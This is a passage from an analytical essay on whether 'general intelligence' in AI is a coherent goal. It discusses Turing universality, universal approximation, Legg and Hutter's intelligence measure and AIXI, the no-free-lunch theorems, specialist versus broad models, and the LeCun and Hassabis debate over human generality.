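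Their experiment is closer to ordinary use. They gave language models 1,300 arithmetic expressions with between 1 and 30 operators. The models either answered in a single response or worked step by step, repeatedly choosing an operation and calculating it while simple software wrote the result back into the expression. Working step by step raised the accuracy of one model, GLM4.5-air, from 73% to 83%, and by 35 percentage points on the longest expressions. On short expressions it was sometimes no better, since every extra step is another chance to make a mistake. This is good evidence about how to organise a long calculation, but nobody could have predicted the results at thirty operators from a theorem about unlimited lengths.

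### From "could run" to "will find"

Arguments from universality to general ability tend to slip between two statements:

- For every task, there is a program that this machine could run to do it.
- For every task, this machine will find that program within its budget.

Turing's theorem supports the statement about what the machine could run, if "task" means a computable task. Finding the program also requires searching for it, recognising it as the right one, and finishing before the time and memory run out, and universality guarantees none of these. For example, Rule 110 can run a program that translates French, but its update rule doesn't search for one.

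Li and Wang try to fill the gap with a remark that a transformer could simulate a search for the program, using a method Leonid Levin published in 1973. Levin's search runs all possible programs side by side, gives shorter ones more time, and checks their outputs. For problems whose solutions are easy to check, it is as fast as the best possible algorithm apart from a constant factor. Li and Wang conclude that a single transformer of constant size can in principle achieve "a form of general reasoning ability".

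But the constant factor is enormous. A program *l* bits long gets about 1/2<sup>*l*</sup> of the total running time, so the search takes roughly 2<sup>*l*</sup> times as long as the program would alone. Suppose a problem's best program is 100 bits long, about as much information as a dozen typed characters, and runs in a microsecond. The search would take about 40 million billion years to finish running it. Most useful programs are far longer than 100 bits. So a claim that a design can learn anything computable "given enough time", like the one Hassabis made, is not very informative without an estimate of the time needed.

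When a chatbot writes a working program on request, it finds that program far faster than Levin's search would. Our evidence for this ability comes from watching chatbots write programs, and we would have the same evidence if nobody had proved a transformer universal. Cui and colleagues recommend that theorists state results in terms of explicit resource budgets and what a model can learn, since Turing-completeness doesn't settle whether a model can acquire a solution or use it reliably.

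### Networks that come close to any function

Other theorems concern neural networks as functions that take numbers as input and give numbers as output. In 1989 George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, proved that fairly simple networks can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired.

More exactly, take a continuous function *f* on a closed and bounded region of inputs, and any margin of error ε greater than zero. Then there is a network *g* that differs from *f* by less than ε at every point in the region. The network needs only one layer of units between input and output, and has the form

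*g*(*x*) = *a*<sub>1</sub>σ(*w*<sub>1</sub>·*x* + *b*<sub>1</sub>) + … + *a*<sub>*N*</sub>σ(*w*<sub>*N*</sub>·*x* + *b*<sub>*N*</sub>)

Here σ is a fixed S-shaped curve, *N* is the number of units, and the *a*, *w* and *b* are the numbers that training adjusts. It is easy to see why this works with a single input. Subtracting an S-curve from a slightly shifted copy leaves a bump, and with enough bumps of the right heights side by side we can trace any curve.

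The theorem puts no limit on *N*. If a function of one input between 0 and 1 never changes faster than its input does, a staircase with ten steps can stay within 0.05 of it. With two inputs, the same method needs 100 steps, one for each square of a grid. With the 784 inputs of a 28-by-28-pixel black-and-white picture, it needs 10<sup>784</sup>. Cleverer constructions do much better when the function has a convenient structure. But a counting argument shows that, for functions this smooth in general, the information needed to pick out the right one grows exponentially with the number of inputs, whatever network is used.

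The theorem also gives no way of finding the right *a*, *w* and *b*, and its proof doesn't involve training. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest showed that even deciding whether a network of three units can fit a given set of examples is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves it efficiently in every case. Large networks usually train much better than this worst case might suggest, but that depends on real data and training methods, and researchers learned it mostly by experiment.

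A function that fits every example perfectly may still be the wrong one. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, give an example from intelligence tests. The sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 fits the formula 2*k*, which makes the next number 10. But it also fits 2*k*<sup>4</sup> − 20*k*<sup>3</sup> + 70*k*<sup>2</sup> − 98*k* + 48, which makes the next number 58. A universal approximator can represent both formulas, so its universality doesn't help in choosing between them. The no-free-lunch theorems start from this difficulty.

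Polynomials, like neural networks, can approximate any continuous function on a closed interval, as Karl Weierstrass proved in 1885, but people don't regard them as a form of general intelligence. If neural networks are more useful than polynomials for language or images, the reason must be a difference between them.

### Scoring an agent in every computable environment

We prefer 10 to 58 because 2*k* is the simpler rule. Legg and Hutter built this preference for simplicity, often called Occam's razor, into a measure of intelligence for any agent. Their measure, unlike the theorems about computation and approximation, concerns how well an agent does when it has to learn.

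An agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent replies with an action. In one example, the environment tosses two coins, the agent guesses how many will land heads, and a correct guess earns a reward. If the coins are fair, the best guess is one head, but if they are biased, an agent that notices can do better with a different guess. Almost any game or test can take this form. The environments must be computable, meaning a program could calculate the probabilities of what they will do next, and the total reward an environment gives can never exceed 1.

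The agent's universal intelligence is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2<sup>−*K*(μ)</sup> *V*(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all such environments μ, and *V*(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent π can expect in μ. *K*(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a random string of the same length almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight.

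A program's length depends on the language it is written in, so the definition needs a *reference machine*, a universal machine that runs all these programs. Universality ensures that every computable environment has some program on the machine, and therefore some weight.

Deep Blue scores very low on this measure because chess is a fairly complex environment and so has a small weight. A basic learner that keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action, and usually repeats the most rewarding action, scores higher because it can exploit simple patterns in almost any environment.

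AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment that could have produced its experience so far, weights each one by its simplicity, works through all possible futures, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build it, because no program can compute *K*. The proof that AIXI is the most intelligent agent is also less informative than it sounds, because AIXI maximises a weighted sum of rewards, and Legg and Hutter derived their measure from an earlier ranking of agents that Hutter had designed to match AIXI's equations.

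The measure deliberately sets no limit on resources. Legg and Hutter consider adding resource limits to a definition of intelligence "either superfluous, or wrong". They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. That is a fair point about intelligence, but ignoring resources limits what we can learn from the measure about real systems. An agent loses reward if it needs many attempts to learn, but not if it computes for a century before each move.

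### How much depends on the reference machine

As a toy case, suppose there are only three environments, A, B and C, with *K* of 1, 2 and 3, so their weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. A specialist earns the full reward of 1 in A and nothing in B or C, while an all-rounder earns 0.5 in all three. Now suppose the values of *K* are reversed on another reference machine.

| *K* of A, B and C | Specialist's score | All-rounder's score |
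|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.5 | 0.4375 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0.125 | 0.4375 |

The specialist wins with the original values, although it fails in two out of three environments. When the values are reversed, its score drops to 0.125 and it loses, so choosing a reference machine in effect means choosing a task distribution. The measure is a weighted average, so it need not reward breadth, and Deep Blue scores badly only because its speciality has a long description.

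The usual defence is a theorem about Kolmogorov complexity. If a program of *c* bits lets one machine imitate another, then anything's complexity on the first machine is at most *c* bits more than on the second. A fixed constant doesn't matter for many purposes, but here *c* is in the exponent, so it can change a weight by a factor of 2<sup>*c*</sup>. With 100 bits, that factor is about 10<sup>30</sup>. In the toy case, two bits were enough to reverse the ranking. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that a different reference machine can change the ranking of agents. They expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine is simple, but they don't prove it.

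Eight years later, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed how large the effect can be. For any computable policy, such as always doing nothing, the paper constructs a reference machine that gives a very large weight to one particular trap. The trap behaves like an ordinary environment while the agent follows the policy, but never pays any reward again once the agent departs from it. An AIXI that uses this machine will follow the policy as long as it expects even a small reward from doing so. It never learns that the trap isn't real, because it would have to depart from the policy to find out.

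So some versions of AIXI score as close as we like to the lowest possible intelligence when we measure them with a different reference machine. Any computable policy, even doing nothing, can also score as close as we like to the maximum if we choose the reference machine to suit it. When predicting a sequence of bits, AIXI with a badly chosen machine can get only one bit in three right, which is worse than tossing a coin.

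Passive prediction avoids this problem because the predictor sees the next symbol whatever it guessed. The evidence therefore eventually corrects a bad starting assumption, and changing the reference machine changes the total number of errors only by a constant. An agent, however, mostly sees the consequences of its own actions. If its assumptions lead it to avoid exploring, it may never collect the evidence that would correct them.

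Leike and Hutter also prove that a more modest claim for AIXI, that it is Pareto optimal, is true of every policy. An agent is Pareto optimal if no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. For any two policies that differ, there is a computable environment that gives full reward forever to an agent that makes the first policy's choice at the point where they differ, and no reward to an agent that doesn't.

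It is difficult to find a rule that excludes these contrived reference machines, which Leike and Hutter agree are unnatural. An obvious rule would accept only machines that need few extra bits to imitate a standard one. But a machine that makes AIXI follow a policy whenever the policy's expected reward is above 0.001 needs only about ten extra bits to run the standard machine's programs. Imitation in the other direction takes more bits because it requires a description of the policy, but "do nothing" has a short description. We would also still have to choose the standard machine. Markus Müller tried to identify the most natural machines by how easily universal machines can imitate one another, and found that the calculation has no stable solution.

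Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, objects to the weights. He points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at 100 or below. The figure of 100 is best taken as an illustration, because there are more environments at each higher level of complexity, which partly makes up for their smaller weights. But the core of the objection is easy to prove. The weights add up to no more than 1, and no environment gives a total reward above 1. So for any margin, say 0.01, some finite list of environments determines every agent's score to within that margin, however the agent does in the infinitely many others.

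This objection counts against treating the score as a measure of breadth in the everyday sense. Bookkeeping and nursing involve so many facts about people and institutions that they would need very long descriptions on any natural reference machine, so an agent could be hopeless at both and lose almost none of its score. But a simple environment isn't necessarily an easy one. Rule 110 takes eight bits to specify and can behave like any computer, so a short program can produce extremely hard problems. Legg and Hutter also justify the weights on the grounds that an agent ought to do well when the simplest explanation of its experience is the right one.

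Alexander suggests comparing two agents by treating the environments as voters, each of which votes for the agent that earns more reward in it. This requires a rule for which infinite sets of voters count as a majority. Suitable rules exist, but logicians have proved that the only ones anyone can write down let a single environment decide every comparison. Different rules also give different winners. The proposal removes the bias towards simple environments, but the ranking still depends on an arbitrary choice, as Alexander acknowledges.

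Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI may still serve as a "gold standard" for AI, but only relative to a reference machine. I don't think that is trivial if "standard" means a fully specified ideal. Once someone has chosen the machine, the measure specifies a set of tasks, gives each a weight and scores each by expected reward, which is more than OpenAI's charter does. Researchers who agreed on the machine could disagree about an agent's score only because they can't calculate it exactly.

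For practical tests, Legg and Hutter suggest sampling environments and replacing *K* with a version by Levin that also counts running time, which makes it computable. An older test by José Hernández-Orallo used Levin's version to grade letter-sequence puzzles, and people have taken it. The test covers only prediction, so an agent never has to act to find anything out.

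## Do the no-free-lunch theorems rule out a general system?

The theorems rule out a system that succeeds at every possible problem, but not one that succeeds across a very wide range of the problems people have. They start from the fact that more than one rule can fit the same data. For example, the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 could continue with 10 or with 58. If every rule that fits the data counts equally, no method of choosing among them does better than any other.

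### When every problem counts equally

Suppose a problem has four possible inputs, each with a label of 0 or 1. A learner sees three of the labels and has to predict the fourth.

| Input | Label seen | If the rule is "or" | If the rule is "exclusive or" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | none | 1 | 0 |

Both rules fit the three labels, but "or" gives 1 for the unseen input and "exclusive or" gives 0. If the two rules are equally likely, every learner has an even chance of predicting the unseen label correctly. The same holds for any other labels on the first three inputs. Over all 16 ways of labelling the four inputs, every learner gets the unseen one right in exactly 8.

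Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved this in general. Take a finite set of inputs, let a target *f* be any assignment of labels to all of them, and let *d* be the examples that the learner has seen. Let *C* be the learner's rate of wrong labels, counting only inputs outside *d*. Then, for any two learners *A* and *B*,

(1/*N*) Σ *C*(*f*, *A*, *d*) = (1/*N*) Σ *C*(*f*, *B*, *d*)

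where both sums run over all *N* targets that agree with *d*, each with the same weight, 1/*N*. With two labels, both averages are 1/2. The theorem covers foolish learners too. Cross-validation is the standard practice of holding back some data and choosing whichever method predicts it best. On this average it ties with "anti-cross-validation", which chooses the method that predicts the held-back data worst.

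Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved a companion theorem about search. Here the task might be to find the highest value of a function *f* by looking at one point after another, and an algorithm *a* is a rule for choosing the next point from the results so far. The points and the possible values are finite in number, and looking at a point twice doesn't count as a new step. If *y*<sub>*m*</sub> is the list of values found in the first *m* steps, then for any two algorithms

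Σ P(*y*<sub>*m*</sub> | *f*, *m*, *a*<sub>1</sub>) = Σ P(*y*<sub>*m*</sub> | *f*, *m*, *a*<sub>2</sub>)

where the sums run over every possible function, again with equal weight. Any measure of success that depends only on the values found therefore has the same average for both algorithms. If the goal is a maximum, moving uphill does no better on average than moving downhill or looking at random.

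Both results depend on the equal weights. With 20 yes-or-no features there are about a million inputs and 2<sup>1,048,576</sup> possible targets, nearly all of which look like coin tosses. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) note in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that someone who weights all sequences equally must still put the chance of another 1 at one half after seeing a million 1s.

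Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, calls the uniform distribution a tool for proving results about other distributions, and doesn't claim that problems in the world are uniformly distributed. The underlying formula multiplies the probability of each problem by a term for how the algorithm behaves on it, then adds up the products. An algorithm does well if it is "aligned" with the problems it meets, and nothing about the algorithm alone can guarantee that.

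### When a learner must fail somewhere

*Understanding Machine Learning*, a textbook by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David, gives a different no-free-lunch theorem, that for every learner there is a problem on which it does badly and another learner does well. This theorem isn't about averages. Hirata (2025), in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*, wrote a proof of it that a computer can check.

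The proof uses a set of inputs twice as large as the number of examples the learner will see, so at least half the inputs stay unseen. If coin tosses set the labels, the learner is wrong on average on half of the unseen inputs, which is at least a quarter of all inputs. Since the average error is at least a quarter, some particular labelling must give an error of at least a quarter. Another learner that ignores the data and always outputs that labelling makes no errors on it. Although the proof uses random labels, its conclusion doesn't depend on how likely any problem is.

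Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, think the lesson worth keeping is that no learner working from data alone does well in every situation where some learner does. They reject Wolpert's stronger reading, that all learners are equivalent on average, because he never justifies weighting all situations equally. Wolpert did argue that changing the weights could favour one algorithm as easily as another, so uniform weights represent the average case. But this argument averages over all possible weightings, which raises the same question of why they should count equally.

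Calling one learner more general than another can make sense if the theorems show only that each learner fails somewhere, but not if they show that all learners are equivalent. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite results by Gordon Belot on predicting endless sequences of 0s and 1s. In his settings, for every learner there is another that does well everywhere the first does and in further cases too, so no learner is best. This fits Goertzel's comparative use of "general".

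### The case against general systems

Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorems against definitions of AGI based on "true generality". They argue that no single algorithm works best on every problem, so a definition that covers everything computable sets a goal nobody can reach. They also argue from the theorems that specialised systems will outperform general ones in practice, since an algorithm does better than others by fitting its target problem.

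If "general" means succeeding at every problem, the textbook theorem rules out a general system, without assuming that all problems carry equal weight. But hardly anyone who builds or sells AI uses the word this way, and the theorem doesn't rule out a system that succeeds at every problem in a limited domain. A system could fail on a vast number of random labellings and still do everything an office needs.

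Wolpert and Macready's theorem implies only that a broad system's successes are offset by failures on other problems. The argument that specialists win also requires those other problems to matter. Goldfeder and colleagues give them no weight in their own goal, superhuman adaptable intelligence. Such a system is a learner, so the theorems apply to it as much as to AGI. The only reason its failures elsewhere don't matter is that its domain leaves out useless problems, and a definition of AGI can leave them out too.

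When all functions in a set are weighted equally, all search algorithms tie on that set if and only if it is closed under permutation, which means that shuffling the inputs of any function in the set always gives a function in the set. *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, by Igel and Toussaint, builds on this condition, which others had proved, and gives a formula for the number of sets that meet it. For functions with eight inputs and two possible values, only 511 sets out of about 10<sup>77</sup> do.

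That count doesn't settle much by itself, because it assumes that all sets of problems are equally likely, and that kind of assumption is in dispute. Their other argument is better. On a realistic temperature map, neighbouring places never differ by the full range between the hottest and coldest places on Earth, but shuffling the map could put those two extremes side by side. A set of realistic maps is therefore not closed under permutation. The same reasoning applies wherever nearby inputs tend to have similar values.

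Wolpert points out that showing that the real distribution of problems is non-uniform does not by itself give a reason to prefer one algorithm to another. Under some non-uniform distributions, all algorithms still perform equally well on average, and Igel and Toussaint worked out the exact conditions for this in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. A defender of general systems needs evidence that real problems have a common structure and that some learner fits it.

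### Simple data and learners that prefer it

Goldblum and colleagues looked for that evidence using Kolmogorov complexity, the shortest-program measure that Legg and Hutter used for their weights. Most possible datasets are as hard to compress as random strings, but real ones are not. An ordinary compression program reduced a collection of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes, compared with 837 megabytes after the researchers shuffled the data at random. A uniformly random dataset would have less than a 1 in 10<sup>1,000,000,000</sup> chance of compressing as well as the reviews did.

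They also proved a theorem that links compression to learning. Anyone with a good classifier can store a set of labels compactly by recording only what the classifier fails to predict. Random labels almost certainly have no compact form, so no classifier of limited size can predict many of them. Precisely, for *n* examples with random labels from *k* classes, with probability at least 1 − δ every classifier *p* satisfies

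CE(*p*) ≥ ln *k* − (ln 2/*n*)(*K*(*p*) + 2 log<sub>2</sub> *K*(*p*) + log<sub>2</sub>(1/δ) + *c*)

CE is the cross-entropy, a penalty for giving low probability to the correct labels, and ln *k* is the penalty for guessing. *K*(*p*) is the complexity of the classifier, and *c* is a small constant. If the classifier stays the same size while *n* grows, the subtracted term approaches zero, and the classifier does no better than guessing even on its training examples. So the uniform average in Wolpert's theorem is mostly an average over problems that nobody could learn.

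Their experiments tested whether neural networks suit simple data in general or only the kind they were designed for. They turned each row of tables on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on adverts into a small picture, with one pixel per entry, and trained an image network on the pictures. Image networks are built on the assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together, which is meaningless for the columns of a table. The networks still predicted well on new rows. A mathematical guarantee based on how far the trained networks could be compressed accounted for most of their performance.

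Another experiment used number sequences generated by short formulas such as (2 + *i*) × *i*, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The probability that the language model GPT-3 gave to a sequence fell exponentially as the shortest formula for it got longer. Larger versions of GPT-3 favoured simple sequences more strongly than smaller ones.

GPT-3 could have learned this preference from its training text, so they also tested untrained versions of GPT-2 with random settings. They had each model generate 100,000 sequences of 100 binary symbols, and measured a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest block that produces it when repeated. Uniformly random sequences had an average complexity of 98.36. The untrained models averaged about 98.0, and the trained ones between 46 and 61. The untrained models' preference is statistically beyond doubt but tiny, so nearly all of the trained models'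 preference in this test came from the training text.

These results are good evidence that one kind of learner can suit many subjects. They are weaker evidence about the world as a whole, because people tend to collect and publish datasets in which they expect to find a pattern. Goldblum and colleagues call several of the experiments proofs of concept and accept that mathematics cannot prove facts about the distribution of real data.

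### Is "the world is simple" just another assumption?

Wolpert's reply to such arguments is that a preference for short programs is an assumption about which problems are likely. Under that assumption, some algorithms are better than others, as the theorems would lead us to expect. The past success of simple rules doesn't justify this assumption, because to conclude that they will keep working, we have to assume that the future resembles the past. David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that this makes the argument circular.

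Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that every learner working from data alone has a bias, but deny that machine learning rests on a single assumption about the universe. They borrow the philosopher Elliott Sober's point that although every inference from experience needs some assumption, it doesn't follow that they all need the same one. In practice, a user gives a learning method both the data and a model, which is a set of candidate rules suited to the problem. The method is justified relative to that model.

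For example, suppose the method picks whichever of *M* candidates made the fewest mistakes on *n* independent examples. Its expected error on new cases from the same source is at most √(ln *M* / (2*n*)) above that of the best candidate. With a million candidates and 10,000 examples, that is about 2.6 percentage points. A method that picks the candidate with the most mistakes has an expected error within the same margin of the worst candidate's. In this sense, the first method is better whatever the source of the data.

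This doesn't show that the set contains a good candidate. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) draws the same distinction between a justification relative to a model and an absolute justification, which no model has. Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge that asking why we should trust a particular model soon leads back to Hume's problem. They also note that deep learning fits their account less well, because its method and model are hard to separate.

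A general system makes this harder. If a person supplies a suitable model for each new problem, the person does part of the work, as the users of the General Problem Solver did when they wrote its problem descriptions. If the system chooses its own models, the system and its choices together form a learner that works from data alone, and that learner must have a bias. Goldblum and colleagues show that choosing a model can take little data. A procedure that tests 100 million models on 20,000 held-back examples and keeps the best has a more than 99% chance of estimating that model's accuracy to within 3.4 percentage points. But this assumes that later cases come from the same source as the held-back ones, and that at least one of the models is good.

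So a general system rests on an assumption that nobody can prove without assuming something else. So does a chess program that learns from past games, or a doctor who expects a drug to work tomorrow because it worked today. The objection is serious in philosophy, but it applies equally to narrow and general learners.

### Finite energy and endless tasks

Goldfeder and colleagues restate their case in terms of resources. They argue that a system that divides a finite amount of energy among finitely many tasks should outperform one that divides the same amount among infinitely many, because in the limit each task in the infinite set gets no energy.

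The arithmetic is right if the system has to learn each task separately. With a budget *E*, no more than *E*/*e* tasks can receive an amount *e* each. But someone who learns long addition can then do any number of sums without learning each one separately. Suppose a task takes 10 units of effort to learn, and 8 of those units go to a skill all the tasks share, such as reading. A hundred specialists would need 1,000 units in total, while one system that learned all hundred tasks would need 8 + 100 × 2 = 208, because it would learn the shared skill only once.

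The saving is limited, because if every task needs 2 units of its own, infinitely many tasks will still exhaust any finite budget. The argument therefore rules out a finite system that has mastered infinitely many unrelated subjects. But Goldfeder and colleagues also reject a definition by Morris and colleagues as unachievable with finite resources, even though that definition uses human performance as its standard. People already do the tasks in question with finite brains and finite schooling.

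*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) contains a theorem that favors generalists. It concerns the loss a language model incurs in predicting text when its internal states fail to distinguish different situations. A model with no such loss on a mixture of tasks has none on any task in the mixture, so it matches every specialist on the specialist's own task. A specialist that represents two situations the same way incurs this loss on any other task where the difference between them matters. The theorem assumes the model has enough capacity to keep every useful distinction, and handling more tasks makes its predictions less accurate only when it lacks that capacity.

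When capacity is limited, as it often is, tasks can interfere with each other. Goldfeder and colleagues call this negative transfer, though they accept that tasks with a common structure can also help each other. *Upcycling Language Models for Multiple Specialized Domains* (2026) measured the interference while adding specialist subjects to existing general models. One earlier method lowered scores on five of ten general tests for a Llama model and three of ten for a Qwen model. The paper's own method keeps a general component and trains the system to send general questions to it. With this method, only two of the Llama model's scores fell, from 60.02 to 59.92 and from 80.09 to 79.52.

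Goldfeder and colleagues treat such routing as a concession that specialisation works. They are right, but the concession is about how to build a system. A system made of specialists can still be broad, because breadth depends on what the whole system can do.

### Broad models against specialists

A system designed entirely around one well-defined task usually beats a more general system at that task. Goldfeder and colleagues cite AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and the chess programs that easily beat the best human player. They expect that a system that had to both predict protein shapes and fold laundry would do worse than AlphaFold on proteins. That is plausible, but they infer it from the theorems and from negative transfer, and don't report a test of it.

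Among language models the results are mixed. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) tests reasoning about real experiments. On this test, 24 general-purpose models averaged 37.3%, and four models specialised in science averaged 25.0%. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026), a report by the model's own developers, compares this broad model with a biology specialist trained on the same underlying biological data. It reports that the broad model scored 78.14 and the specialist 2.57 on a test about protein fluorescence, and 72.70 and 19.79 respectively on one about protein function.

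Neither comparison isolates the effect of specialisation. *Science Edge Evaluation* acknowledges that its general models differ from the specialists in size, training and settings, and Intern-S1-Pro is larger than the model it was compared with and had better-worded data. Scores can vary widely even among models that aren't specialised. On an astronomy test in *Rethinking Domain Specialization for Open-Ended Scientific Reasoning in Astronomy Language Models* (2026), three general-purpose models scored 0.10 (Gemma 3 4B), 0.39 (Gemma 4 31B) and 0.67 (GPT-5.5). If a small specialist loses to GPT-5.5, its size may be the reason.

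Comparisons within one family of models are fairer, but their results are mixed. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) compared an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a version given extra medical training. The medical version did worse on both tests of medical jargon and was more overconfident about specialist terms. *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (2026) gave models extra training in one of six domains and measured perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. On their own domains, the specialists improved on the models they started from by an average of 22% to 40%, depending on the model family. However, a model that predicts a domain's text better may not answer questions about it better.

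So extra training on a subject doesn't reliably make a model better at that subject's tasks, and a strong broad model often beats a weak specialized one. This doesn't contradict the theorems, which concern all possible problems and imply nothing about medicine or proteins in particular.

Even if the best specialist always won at its own task, a broad system could still be general. It could lose to AlphaFold on proteins and to a chess program at chess, yet reach the "Competent AGI" level of Morris and colleagues, which is defined by comparison with the median skilled adult. The theorems rule out a learner that is best, or even good, at every possible problem. They don't limit how many of the tasks people care about a single system can do well, because those tasks are a tiny and highly structured part of all possible problems.

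## Are human beings general?

People are far more general than any other animal, but they cannot learn every possible task. Nearly everyone in the debate accepts both claims. Even so, two of the best-known people in AI publicly disagreed in December 2025 about whether human beings are general. Many definitions of AGI are based on the assumption that they are.

### LeCun against Hassabis

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, said on a podcast that there is "no such thing as general intelligence". According to The Decoder, he argued that the phrase is used to mean human-level intelligence, and that human intelligence is highly specialised. People think of themselves as general, he said, "but it's simply an illusion". He gave the example of chess, where a good player has to explore a branching tree of possible moves and replies, but people lack the speed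 and memory to explore much of it. He also cited Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers mastered calculus and other things people find hard decades ago, while robots still can't do what a cat can do.

LeCun had earlier told an audience at Columbia University that he hated the term AGI because "humans are highly specialized" (Currin, 2024, *Meta’s Yann LeCun Asks How AIs will Match — and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence*).

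Demis Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He wrote that brains are "extremely general". Citing the no-free-lunch theorem, he accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from. But he argued that in theory a general system can learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data, and he called human brains and AI foundation models "approximate Turing Machines". He acknowledged that the chess champion Magnus Carlsen may not play perfectly, since Carlsen has limited memory and time to move. But Hassabis was amazed that people had invented chess at all, along with science and the 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

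Of the two arguments in this reply, the one from Turing machines is weaker, because a computer with no software is universal too. The one from chess and aircraft is about what people have learned to do, and it doesn't depend on Turing's work.

In February 2026, Goldfeder, LeCun and two colleagues replied that they had not confused universal intelligence with general intelligence. They take universal intelligence to mean acting well in every computable environment, and Hassabis's general intelligence to mean adapting to any computable task given enough time and resources. They argue that people can do neither. They doubt that brains are even approximately Turing-complete, and say that even if brains are, finite memory, time and attention restrict us to "a tiny sliver of possible problems".

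But Hassabis had already accepted that finite systems are limited. Suppose a chess program takes a hundred billion simple steps to choose a move. Carlsen could follow the same instructions with pencil and paper, and at one step per second he would find the same move in about 3,000 years. So he could match the program with unlimited time, but not during a game. Hassabis's claim about Turing machines concerns unlimited time, while most of the reply to it concerns limited time.

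### The evidence that people are specialised

LeCun gave a more detailed argument in an earlier interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, part of which appears in AI Podcast Clips' *Yann LeCun*. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, which he treats as a million bits of input to the visual cortex. He imagined a device that shuffled these signals in a fixed but random way, and was certain that the visual cortex could not handle the result, because signals from neighbouring points in a scene would reach neurons that are far apart in the cortex and not connected to each other.

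He then asked what share of all the yes-or-no functions of those million bits the visual cortex could compute. A million bits can form 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> patterns, or about 10<sup>301,030</sup>. A function can answer yes or no to each pattern, so there are 2 to the power of 10<sup>301,030</sup> functions. A brain that stored a quadrillion bits could be in at most 2 to the power of 10<sup>15</sup> states, so it could compute at most that many functions.

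The count is correct, but a data centre also fails at nearly all of these functions, most of which are random labellings like those in the no-free-lunch theorems. So the count is no reason to call people more specialised than anything else.

The shuffled nerve is better evidence, because a fairly simple program could handle it. Neighbouring points in a scene usually have similar brightness, so the program could work out which signals come from neighbouring points by how often they match. If LeCun is right, the cortex depends on a particular wiring that other learners don't need. However, this is a thought experiment, and he bases his confidence on what he knows of the brain's anatomy.

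Goldfeder and colleagues argue mainly from chess. They say that Carlsen is the peak of human adaptation to the game but is bad at it compared with the best computers, and that we call him good only because other people are worse. They add that many animals can do things that people can't do well, such as echolocate.

These examples show that human abilities have limits, but the comparison with computers also shows that how good a player seems depends on the opponent chosen for comparison. Goldfeder and colleagues say that Carlsen is not "objectively good at chess", but their objective standard is another player, a machine. By the same reasoning, this year's programs would become bad at chess if next year's beat them easily.

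LeCun also argues that we feel general because we can't notice the problems we are unable to imagine. At a summit in Delhi in February 2026, he said that people "can only imagine problems we ourselves can understand", according to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*. He gave route planning, chess and solving equations as examples of things people are terrible at, but people understand all three well enough to have written the programs that beat them. Nobody can give an example of a problem that nobody can conceive of, so this argument has to rest on counting functions. The count proves that such problems exist but gives no reason to think they matter.

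The strongest claim in the paper is that people adapt superbly "within the range of tasks that we evolved to address" and poorly outside it. Taken literally, this is false, because people are good at algebra and aircraft design, and we didn't evolve to do either. Goldfeder and colleagues could reply, probably correctly, that algebra draws on abilities that evolved for something else, much as programmers use a visual system that evolved for spotting predators. But if the evolved range includes every task that evolved abilities can handle, the claim means only that people can learn whatever human brains can learn.

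LeCun himself often uses human learning as the standard that AI fails to meet. In the Columbia talk he said that any 17-year-old can learn to drive in 20 hours of practice, whereas cars that can drive themselves everywhere still don't exist. In the Fridman interview he agreed that people are "general to all the things we can imagine", but he called this a very tiny part of what is possible.

### Generality in degrees

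Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend the concept of general intelligence in *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that a peregrine falcon can dive through the air at 240 miles per hour and a sperm whale can dive miles below the surface of the sea. Neither animal can do what the other does, but people have flown faster than the falcon and dived deeper than the whale in vehicles they designed. People did not evolve an instinct for either, so they must have learned how.

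Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people are not universal and can't match the best chess programs, at least within the time limits of a game. They hold that generality comes in degrees. The chess computer Deep Blue couldn't play draughts. Go is much harder for computers than chess, and a variant of the first algorithm to master it later broke records in chess and did well at Atari video games. That variant was more general than Deep Blue, though it still couldn't fetch milk from a shop.

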